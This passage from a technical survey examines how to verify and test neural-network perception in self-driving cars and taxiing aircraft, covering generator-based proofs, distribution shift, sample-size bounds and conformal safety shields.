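Unlike a perception contract, a specification over neurons can be checked by a car on any road and by a verifier against the actual network, or at least its final layers.

But a proof about the network's output includes no model of the car. The property that Cheng and colleagues proved for the A9 would still hold if the network suggested going straight throughout a right-hand bend, which would take the car off the road. A single suggestion to steer far left would violate the property even if the car had room to recover. To distinguish the dangerous case from the recoverable one, we need the controller, the car's dynamics and an invariant.

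The taxiing study uses measured error rates to connect neurons to the closed loop. Păsăreanu and colleagues used Prophecy to extract the rules for their guard from 5,554 test images. One rule matched 755 of these images, all of which TaxiNet got wrong. The guard's benefit therefore rests on test data, not on a proof about the neurons.

In principle, the two kinds of specification could be combined. A characteriser could recognise images taken between 0.4 and 0.5 m left of the centre, and a verifier could then try to prove that every estimate the network makes for these images satisfies the perception contract. This proof would replace part of the conformance testing. However, the characteriser would need to be accurate on images where the network misjudges the position, even though it uses the same neurons as input.

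## Simulators and image generators as the source of examples

A characteriser has to infer the car's position from a network's neurons. A simulator already has it, because it renders each image from a position the engineer chose. The ground truth is therefore exact and needs no extra sensors, which is the main reason researchers learned most of the contracts from simulated images. Engineers can also set the fog or the height of the sun, stage near-collisions without endangering anyone, and easily render tens of thousands of images.

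The choice of simulator also settles several questions that the finished contract doesn't mention:

- Which environment parameters vary, and how far. The landing simulations varied the light but not the rain.
- How often each combination occurs. Half of the lane-keeping images of 2022 showed dawn.
- How the simulator draws the scene. If its graphics leave out reflections on wet asphalt, the data contain no errors that such reflections cause.

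### From samples to everything a simulator can draw

In 2020, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, proposed to prove properties of perception for every image that a simulator can produce. They treat the simulator as a function g that turns a configuration s, such as the weather and the positions of all pedestrians, into an image g(s). If p is the perception module, the statement to prove is

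for every configuration s: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

The property Φ can refer to the pedestrians' positions directly because s contains them. For example, Φ can require that s and p(g(s)) never differ by more than a tolerance ε, where p only has to recover the parameters that matter for driving. Φ doesn't need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because anything the simulator draws as a pedestrian counts as one for this purpose.

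A proof of this kind covers rare configurations as well as common ones, so how often each one occurs in a sample no longer matters. The choice of parameters, their ranges and the rendering matter as much as before, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues require simulated images to be realistic and to cover sufficiently diverse situations.

The paper demonstrates the idea on tiny black-and-white images, in which a short script placed obstacles one pixel wide. A small network had to raise an alert if an obstacle was in the lower half. The solver Z3 proved that the network never misses one, taking 0.04 seconds for images of 3 × 3 pixels and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. Three other solvers did not finish the larger images within an hour. The paper counts 19,650 possible 7 × 7 images with at most three obstacles, few enough that a program could have tested each one. The proof achieves more if the solver allowed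 every pattern of black and white pixels, as the printed formulas suggest, because it then covers about 560 trillion images.

A driving simulator is a large graphics program, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left the task of translating one into formulas to future work.

### A generator small enough to verify

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the simulator with a neural network that imitates it. They studied a taxiing aircraft with a much smaller network than Boeing's TaxiNet. They reduced 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane to 8 × 16 grey pixels and used them to train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's generator produces an image for a given position and heading, while its discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from training images. The generator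 learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as training images.

Images can differ even when the aircraft's heading and position across the runway are the same. The centreline is dashed, for example, so the camera may capture a dash or a gap depending on how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway, which its state doesn't include. To account for this, the generator has two more inputs, called latents, which take random values between −1 and 1 during training. It learns to use them for whatever variation the state doesn't explain, but nobody specifies what each one represents.

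Katz and colleagues then joined the generator to the aircraft's own network. The combined network has four inputs, the position, the heading and the two latents, where the aircraft's network alone has 128 pixels. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the lowest and highest steering command that any state in the cell and any latent values can produce.
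3. Use the dynamics to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next step.
4. Follow these transitions to see whether any sequence leads off the runway.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. The result was inconclusive for the others, which were mainly states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. They also proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10° of the runway's direction, settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

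The generator often produced flawed images near the limits of the latent range, so Katz and colleagues restricted both latents to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. Because the latents have no assigned meaning, we can't tell which views of the runway this restriction excluded.

A generator can also omit part of its training data. One version seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered views of a dash. To detect such omissions, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can draw for the same state. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. The version they used for the proof had smaller distances, but all the training images came from one 200 m stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day to future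 work.

### Braking for a stationary car

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the method to a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. Cai and colleagues describe their specification as covering "all images that can be produced by a specific cGAN" (conditional GAN), and add that safety with these images does not guarantee safety in the real world. *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024) uses a generator to verify lane following.

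Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. After each step, the method of Katz and colleagues expands the set of reachable states to whole cells. A slow car moves only a small part of a cell in one step, but this rounding can put it in the next cell, and then the next, until it appears to hit the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m away that hardly moved. When they treated three steps as one large network, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Random simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

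Because the latents have no physical meaning, a verifier also has to allow for a wide range of images that the camera may never produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the latents, so that the generator draws exactly one image per state. The calculated ranges for the safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, a better way of dividing the starting states also reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%. But a proof based on one image per state does not cover changes in light or weather.

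### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latents but made each one a physical quantity with a known range. Their generator is a world model, a network that learns to produce the observations of an environment. The state determines the geometry of the image. The latents z then change its appearance by adjusting each channel h, which is one layer of the image or of the grid of numbers from which the network draws it:

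h becomes (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

Here γ and β are linear functions that the network learns. They scale and shift the whole channel, so they can make the scene brighter or darker but can't move the obstacle.

For the colour version of the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 images from 240 drives in one town of the CARLA simulator. The only latent variable was the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. Their generator took about 30 seconds to train and has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour GAN that Cai and colleagues built.

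The verification first simulates thousands of random starts in each cell, and one collision marks the whole cell as falsified. For the remaining cells, the program calculates limits on the car's distance and speed step by step, for all latent values, and divides a cell further if the limits are too loose. If that fails, it analyses several steps together. Finally, it works backwards from a collision to find every state that could still lead to one in the remaining time, and checks that the car can't be in any of these states. This backward calculation decided most of the safe cells, including 4,216 of the 4,677 in the colour version.

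| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

Akinwande and colleagues report that they resolved over 80% of the colour version, but this includes falsified cells, and they proved only 47% of the cells safe. Most of the falsified cells provide little information about perception. The car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s², so at speed v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the grid, the obstacle is closer than that, and even perfect perception could not prevent a collision. Of the cells in which the simulations found no collision, 72% were proved safe. Nearly all the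 others had not yet been analysed, and the analysis was inconclusive for only three.

The proof for the colour version applies to a simpler perception network than the original. The original uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image and that verifiers handle poorly. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network, but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The simpler network was less accurate, however, with an average error of 0.38 m instead of 0.17 m. The team has not yet proved anything about taxiing with its world model and has only compared the model's images with those from X-Plane.

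### Fog, which the generator can't draw

A proof for a cell shows that the modelled car stops before the obstacle from every distance and speed in the cell, provided that the world model can generate each image. The sun's altitude may take any value from 0° to 90° and may change at every step, which is more variation than a real journey would have. Akinwande and colleagues don't rule out rounding errors in the calculation.

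Suppose the car approaches the obstacle in fog. It is 12 m away and travels at 10 m/s, a state from which it has been proved safe. With full braking it would stop in less than 7 m. But if the fog makes the obstacle look so distant that the controller doesn't brake, the car slows at only 2.53 m/s², needs about 20 m to stop and hits the obstacle. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only images that the world model can generate, and it can't generate fog at any altitude of the sun. The same applies to rain, to night, when the sun is below 0°, and to a street that looks unlike the one town in the training data.

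Engineers could add fog density as a second latent and retrain the generator. The proof would then be harder because it would have to cover a larger set of images, and it would cover fog only as CARLA renders it.

A perception contract remains correct in fog because it doesn't refer to images, but it comes without a proof that the network conforms to it. With a generator, engineers could prove conformance for the images it can draw. They would have to show that for every state s and all latents z, the pair (s, p(g(s, z))) satisfies the contract. This is the statement from 2020 with the contract in place of the tolerance ε. Engineers would still have to test conformance in fog, but they would no longer depend on samples for the conditions the generator covers.

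### Images calculated from geometry

Santa Cruz and colleagues don't train their generator. To draw a black-and-white image of a flat marking, it calculates where a camera would see the corners and colours each pixel inside the resulting outlines. Santa Cruz and colleagues then measure the error of the network they trained on these images, using a grid of camera positions. For positions between the grid points, they limit the error by

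error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the spacing of the grid, and δ is the largest distance between two positions that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. For a road sign, the result in millimetres is 50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 433.7, and the limit on the angle is 21.8°. For a scale model of runway markings, the limits are 2,033 mm and 31.5°.

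The limits for the runway are too loose to be useful. The camera is always inside a region 1.2 m wide, 1.2 m high and 2.8 m deep. If the error is Euclidean distance, a network that always returned the middle of this region, whatever the image, would be wrong by at most 1.64 m and 20°. The limits for the sign are tighter than the error of such a guess. Typical errors are much smaller for both objects. The median is 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway.

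The formula also has a gap, because Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1, but no finite value can limit the change for arbitrarily small camera movements when a black-and-white pixel flips abruptly. Their 500,000 test positions per object all come from the grid, so they don't show whether the formula holds for the positions in between, where it is needed.

Even a sound limit would prove only that the estimate stays within a fixed error bound, for images close enough to the calculated ones. Santa Cruz and colleagues model no controller or vehicle, so their work does not give the share of states from which the system is safe.

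The system can partly check this last condition during operation. It redraws the marking from positions near the estimate and compares the results with the camera image. If fog hid the runway stripes, none of the drawn images would match, and the system would report that the marking is absent instead of returning a wrong position. But the comparison has to tolerate some differences to cope with noise, so another object that resembles the marking could pass.

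### How far generated images are from real ones

Each team measured the gap in its own way:

| Generator | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Training images from X-Plane | Distance to the nearest generated image, with no required maximum |
| Geng and colleagues | Images from the simulators | Car or object deviates by 0.07% to 0.8% of its range in three simple tasks, 4.45% in braking |
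| Akinwande and colleagues | New images from CARLA, in colour | Typical pixel error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | A real camera | Corners of the sign up to about 3 pixels apart at 640 × 480 |

Akinwande and colleagues argue that a more faithful generator makes a proof more informative. Their world model has a lower pixel error than the colour GAN's 0.191, but the comparison favoured the world model, which received the sun's altitude for each image while the GAN's latents stayed at their middle values. They acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Adversarial examples show that a small average error can't provide such a guarantee.

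Geng and colleagues require only that the generated images affect the controller in the same way as the camera's images. They trained their generator to reproduce the controller's commands as well as the pixels, then compared the resulting paths. This is closer to what matters for safety, but they report averages over 20 starts rather than a proven bound. If they proved, for example, that the two paths never differ by more than 1 m, a proof that the modelled car always stops at least 1 m short would also show that the car in the simulator never overshoots.

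Only Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their images with real camera images. They also recorded 1,320 real images of the model runway with other objects in view and showed the errors for 12 of them, all within the calculated limits. The other teams compared generated images with simulated ones, so the gap they measured does not include any difference between the simulator and a real road.

Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. This supports using generators to search for failures. Engineers can check a suspected failure by recreating the situation on a test track, but they have no comparable test for a proof that failures are absent.

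## Rare inputs and conditions absent from the data

The proof for the braking system did not cover fog, because its world model could not draw any. Sampled data can also fall short when they do contain fog. There may be only a handful of foggy images among millions, or the car may end up in a region where fog is far more common than in the data. These problems need different remedies:

- Rare inputs can occur under the sampled conditions, but so seldom that a sample of realistic size contains few or none.
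- Changed frequencies mean that the data cover a condition, but it is more or less common in use.
- Missing conditions cannot appear in the sample, however large it is.

The usual term "distribution shift" covers both changes in how often conditions occur and conditions missing from the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Engineers can give night images more weight only if the data include some.

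As in fog, the perception contract itself remains correct in all three cases, and only conformance suffers. Suppose engineers test a network on images of which 95% show clear weather and 5% show fog, and its estimates satisfy the contract in 99.9% of the clear images and 80% of the foggy ones:

| Conditions in use | Average conformance |
|---|---|
| Same mix as in the test | 98.9% |
| 70% clear, 30% fog | 93.9% |
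| 90% same mix, 10% snow | between 89.0% and 99.0% |

If fog is more common in use than in the test data, the average violation rate is wrong, but the separate rates for clear weather and fog still hold. The data contains no snow, so there is no rate for it. A rare input barely changes the average. If one image in 100,000 contains a glare that always causes a violation, a test on 10,000 images has a 90% chance of missing it, and the measured average is still accurate.

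Snow can also undermine the proof of correctness if the car skids further than the model of the dynamics allows.

### How many samples a rare violation needs

If a network violates its contract at a rate p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n samples without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for lane keeping and landing, needs far more samples for the same conclusion:

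| Violation rate to rule out | Samples needed, with no violation | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for a network that fails half the time, the rate at which chance affects the result most, and it does not narrow when the sample contains no violations. At ten images per second, 3 million images take about 83 hours to record, and 1.5 trillion take more than 4,700 years.

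Even the smaller sample is enough only if it contains no violations. A single violation among the 3 million images raises the upper bound to 4.7/n, or about 1.6 in a million. The bound also applies only to the average violation rate over all conditions. If one image in 10,000 shows fog, the sample contains about 300 foggy images, which can only show that the violation rate in fog is at most 1%.

### From single images to whole runs

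The safety proof covers a run only if every estimate in it satisfies the contract. If each estimate has a 99.9% chance of conforming and violations are independent, a run of 400 images has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing no violations. For 99% of runs to be free of violations, the violation rate per image must be about 0.0025% or lower. Showing this takes about 120,000 independent images without a violation, about as many as 299 runs contain. Engineers who count whole runs instead need no more data and don't have to assume that the images within a run are independent.

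In practice, successive images are similar. In the extreme case, a run of 400 images provides no more evidence than one independent test. Three million images are then equivalent to 7,500 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to 400 in a million.

Correlation between violations also changes the 67% share of runs free of violations, usually raising it. Suppose violations come in bursts of 40 successive images, while average conformance stays at 99.9%. Bursts then occur on average once every 100 runs, so about 99% of runs are free of violations. Depending on how the violations cluster, the share can range from 60% to 99.9%.

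A burst of contract violations is more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose the one-dimensional car is at the lane centre, its contract limits the error in its position estimate to 1 m, and the estimate gets stuck at −1 m. The first command moves the car to 0.5 m. The error is now 1.5 m, which violates the contract, and the next command moves the car to 1 m, the edge of the lane. A correct estimate would then bring it back to 0.5 m, so a single violation does no harm. If the estimate is still −1 m, this second consecutive violation makes the car leave the lane.

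Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, observed this effect of feedback in a simulated vehicle that predicts the movements of others. The vehicle collided only when the others moved far outside the predicted regions. It had fewer collisions when it replanned at every step than when it followed a single plan, even where the others often moved outside those regions.

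### Ranges of probabilities, tested in a new environment

The taxiing study calculated the effect of repeated errors from a table of error rates. Peper, Miao and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each rate with a range and then test whether the ranges fit a new environment. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states and estimates into cells. Collect estimates in each state cell and count how many fall into each estimate cell.
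2. Convert each count into a confidence interval. For example, if 20 of 200 estimates fall into a cell, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 6% to 15%.
3. Combine the intervals with the controller and the dynamics. A model checker then looks for the probabilities within the intervals that make success least likely. The result is a lower bound on the probability of a successful run.
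4. Collect runs with known ground truth in the new environment, and calculate how probable it is that its true error rates lie within the intervals.

In the last step, they first treat all possible combinations of error rates in a cell as equally likely. They update this distribution with the new counts and draw many combinations from it. The share that falls within the intervals is the confidence that the model fits. If that share is 70%, the bound from the third step holds in the new environment with 70% confidence.

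They first tried this on a simulated agent in a square area 12 units wide. The agent had to come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without touching the barriers behind the target. Its estimate of the target's position became less noisy as it approached. With 576 state cells and 200 estimates from each, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5). These bounds are conservative, since the agent succeeded in every test run in the unchanged environment. They also depend heavily on cell size, with a bound of only 3.6% for cells 1 unit wide and 69.5% for cells 0.75 units wide.

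To create new environments, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the estimates and recorded 1,000 runs for each offset:

| Offset | Successful runs | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four samples) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The test perfectly separated the unchanged environment from the shifted ones, but these were easy cases. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58% in this experiment, and an environment counted as different only if its success rate was clearly below 58%. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them conclusively. The results therefore don't show whether the test would detect an environment in which the success rate had fallen from 100% to 80%.

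The second system was a small car that must build momentum to climb out of a valley, with a network that estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car was near the top and at or close to its maximum speed, so these results are weak evidence about the rest of the climb. For this car, the reported fit test used only the noise level from the original data.

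The guarantee for a new environment also needs stronger evidence than the experiments provide. The theorem applies to the lowest confidence across all cells, but the experiments report the median because cells with few new samples gave unstable results. With a median confidence of 70%, the model may fit badly in nearly half of the cells, and these may be the dangerous ones.

The ranges can also miss rare errors, because the algorithm as printed calculates an interval only for estimates that occurred at least once in a cell. An estimate that never occurred among 200 estimates could still have a true rate of 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. The model also draws a new environment at every step, so it does not represent fog that lasts for a whole run.

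### Conformal prediction

The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, gives the controller a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction determines how large the set has to be. They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft, with five positions and three headings, or 15 states. Of 5,500 images, they set aside 15%, or 825, for calibration. For a target of 95%, the method works as follows:

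1. The network outputs a probability for each possible state.
2. Each calibration image receives a score that is high if the network did badly. The usual score is 1 minus the probability of the true state.
3. The 785th smallest of the 825 scores becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

The set then contains the true state with at least 95% probability. The proof assumes only that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 826, so it is among the lowest 785 with probability 785/826, or just over 95%. The guarantee holds for any network, although a bad one produces larger sets.

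The 95% is an average over all images, so it doesn't give the rate for fog. The number of calibration images also limits how high the target can usefully be set. For any target above 825/826, or 99.88%, the set has to contain all 15 states. A miss rate of one in a million would require 999,999 calibration images.

The shield allows a command only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. A command is acceptable in a state if, assuming perfect perception, the robot could then keep its probability of failing within five steps below a chosen limit. When Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 99.5%, the robot failed less often, but the sets grew and often no command was acceptable in every state. At 95%, the robot rarely got stuck and in some settings completed more runs than it did without the sets.

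They state that the guarantee does not yet hold for the moving robot, because it requires calibration images from the states that the shielded robot visits, and theirs came from random positions. One could record new images with the shielded robot and calibrate again, but this would change the sets, which would change the commands and therefore the states the robot visits. They leave this procedure to future work.

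### Calibrating each state separately

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate error rates separately for each state, so the rates don't depend on how often the controller takes the system there. They also assign an interval to state estimates that never occurred in the data, which closes the gap in the 2025 model.

Their shield keeps track of how probable each state is, given all the commands and estimates so far. Suppose there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The next estimate is one that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

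0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 54%

and at most 87%. If a command is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it if the required probability β is 50% but blocks it if β is 60%.

They compared this shield with the conformal one on a taxiing model, in 200 runs of up to 20 steps. Each shield used the setting with which it failed least:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
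| Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Probability ranges | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield avoided failures mostly by stopping the aircraft. Its highest completion rate across settings was 25%, and nearly all the other runs at that setting failed. A simpler shield that tracked a single probability per state completed 38% of runs. These results assume no distribution shift, so the low completion rates reflect how hard the task is with this perception module.

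If the true error rates lie within the intervals, a run of H steps in these models stays safe with probability at least β^H. For β = 95% and 20 steps, this lower bound is 36%. In the corresponding test, 66% of runs did not fail, including those that got stuck. At β = 85%, the lower bound was 4%, and 56.5% of runs did not fail.

The intervals also offer some protection if error rates change in use, but they narrow as the number of samples grows. With 100 times as much data from the same conditions, the model would be more accurate for those conditions, but the intervals would be about a tenth as wide, so a small change in the weather could push the true rates outside them.

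### When calibration and use differ

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 relax the assumption of exchangeability. If engineers know how the frequencies of different conditions have changed, they can weight the calibration scores to match. For example, if 5% of the calibration images show fog but 30% of the images in use do, each foggy image counts six times as much as before, and the threshold rises to reflect the larger errors in fog. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extends this weighting to predictions of a whole probability distribution. Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, so they add a margin for errors in them. Weighting cannot account for snow if the calibration data include no scores from snow.

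Estimating the weights is difficult for complex inputs. When the shift comes from a new controller, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids this difficulty by limiting how far the new controller's behaviour may depart from that of a controller already known to be safe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also deal with shifts caused by a change of controller, and allow for them when setting the error margins. Engineers can't limit changes in the weather, so those shifts need a different approach.

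With a separate threshold for each condition, the guarantee doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. If fog and clear weather each have a threshold that holds 95% of the time, the thresholds hold at least 95% of the time overall for any mix of the two. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses separate thresholds for robots that follow a leader by camera, because errors grow when the leader is near the edge of the image. Each condition needs enough calibration data of its own, and the system has to recognise which condition it is in.

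Rahaman and colleagues instead raise the threshold by enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size. They acknowledge that knowing the size of the shift requires prior knowledge. In their simulation, a vehicle had to avoid two others whose paths varied across ten environments. A generative model learned the prediction errors in five environments and produced synthetic errors for the other five, based on how fast the other two vehicles moved sideways. With the higher threshold, the predicted regions reached the 90% target in all ten environments, and the vehicle was almost always safe. But four of the five new environments lay between ones in the training data. The method interpolates between known conditions, which could work for moderate fog if the data included light and dense fog, but it has no such basis for generating errors in a new kind of condition.

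Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as errors occur, so the shift need not be known in advance. However, Rahaman and colleagues point out that the guarantees of these methods hold only on average over time. A system could therefore make repeated errors just after entering fog and still meet its target by the end of the journey.

Similar images within a run also break exchangeability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one sample and uses its largest perception error as the score. For 95% confidence overall, calibrating each of 400 steps separately would require 99.9875% confidence per step and at least 7,999 calibration runs. With one score per run, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound, although it may be loose. The paper tightens the bound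 by dividing the states into regions and taking the largest error in each. The calibration runs must use the same controller as the final system and start in the same range of situations.

### What each remedy can achieve

A search for failures, like the one that guided the redesign of the lane-keeping controller, is the most direct way to find rare inputs. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give a violation rate, because it doesn't sample images in proportion to how often they occur. It also misses failures in conditions the simulator can't produce.

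Rare-event sampling estimates the violation rate by taking many samples from a rare condition and scaling the result by how often that condition occurs. Suppose fog appears in one image in 10,000. If engineers test 600 foggy images and find no violations, the rate in fog is at most 0.5%, so fog adds at most one violation per 2 million images overall. Random sampling would need about 6 million images to include 600 foggy ones. If fog later becomes more common, engineers only have to change the scaling. However, they must already know that fog is a problem, so it makes sense to search for failures first and then sample the conditions in which they occur.

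Of these remedies, only alarms for unfamiliar inputs, such as the monitors on neuron activations, can respond to a condition nobody thought of. Their reliability in such conditions is hard to measure, because a test needs examples of them. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) fits alarms for a robot-control model to partly covered images, then tests them on shifted and recoloured ones. This is a better test than using more covered images, but the runs repeat the same tasks and starting positions, and the researchers chose all three changes. An alarm that checks one image at a time also can't detect a change in how often a condition occurs. If fog becomes more common, for example, each foggy image may still look familiar.

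Restricting the operating conditions removes known problems. For example, an aircraft that never lands in fog doesn't need a contract that holds in fog. Considering fewer environments, as was done for the landing system, also leaves more samples for each remaining condition. But rare inputs still occur within the permitted conditions, and the aircraft or its operator has to recognise when those conditions no longer hold.

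Engineers can also repeat the test where the system will operate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calculates the probability of safety from the numbers of whole runs and failures, with starting states drawn from actual operating conditions. This approach accounts for changes in how often conditions occur and for new conditions that appear during the test, but it would need about 3 million runs to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

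| Remedy | Rare inputs | Changed frequencies | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for failures | Finds examples but gives no rate | No | Only if the simulator can produce them |
| Rare-event sampling | Yes, for known conditions | Yes, if the new frequencies are known | No |
| Alarms | Only if the input looks unfamiliar | Not from single images | Partly, with unknown reliability |
| Narrower operating conditions | Only those with a known cause | Yes, for excluded conditions | Yes, if the system recognises the limits |
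| New test at the place of use | No | Yes | Only those that occur during the test |

A system with alarms and operating limits also needs a safe response for when an alarm goes off or a limit is reached. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for a person to take over. An aircraft about to land has to abort and climb. A car that drives into sudden fog has to slow down without being hit from behind, even though its estimates of position and distance may be wrong.
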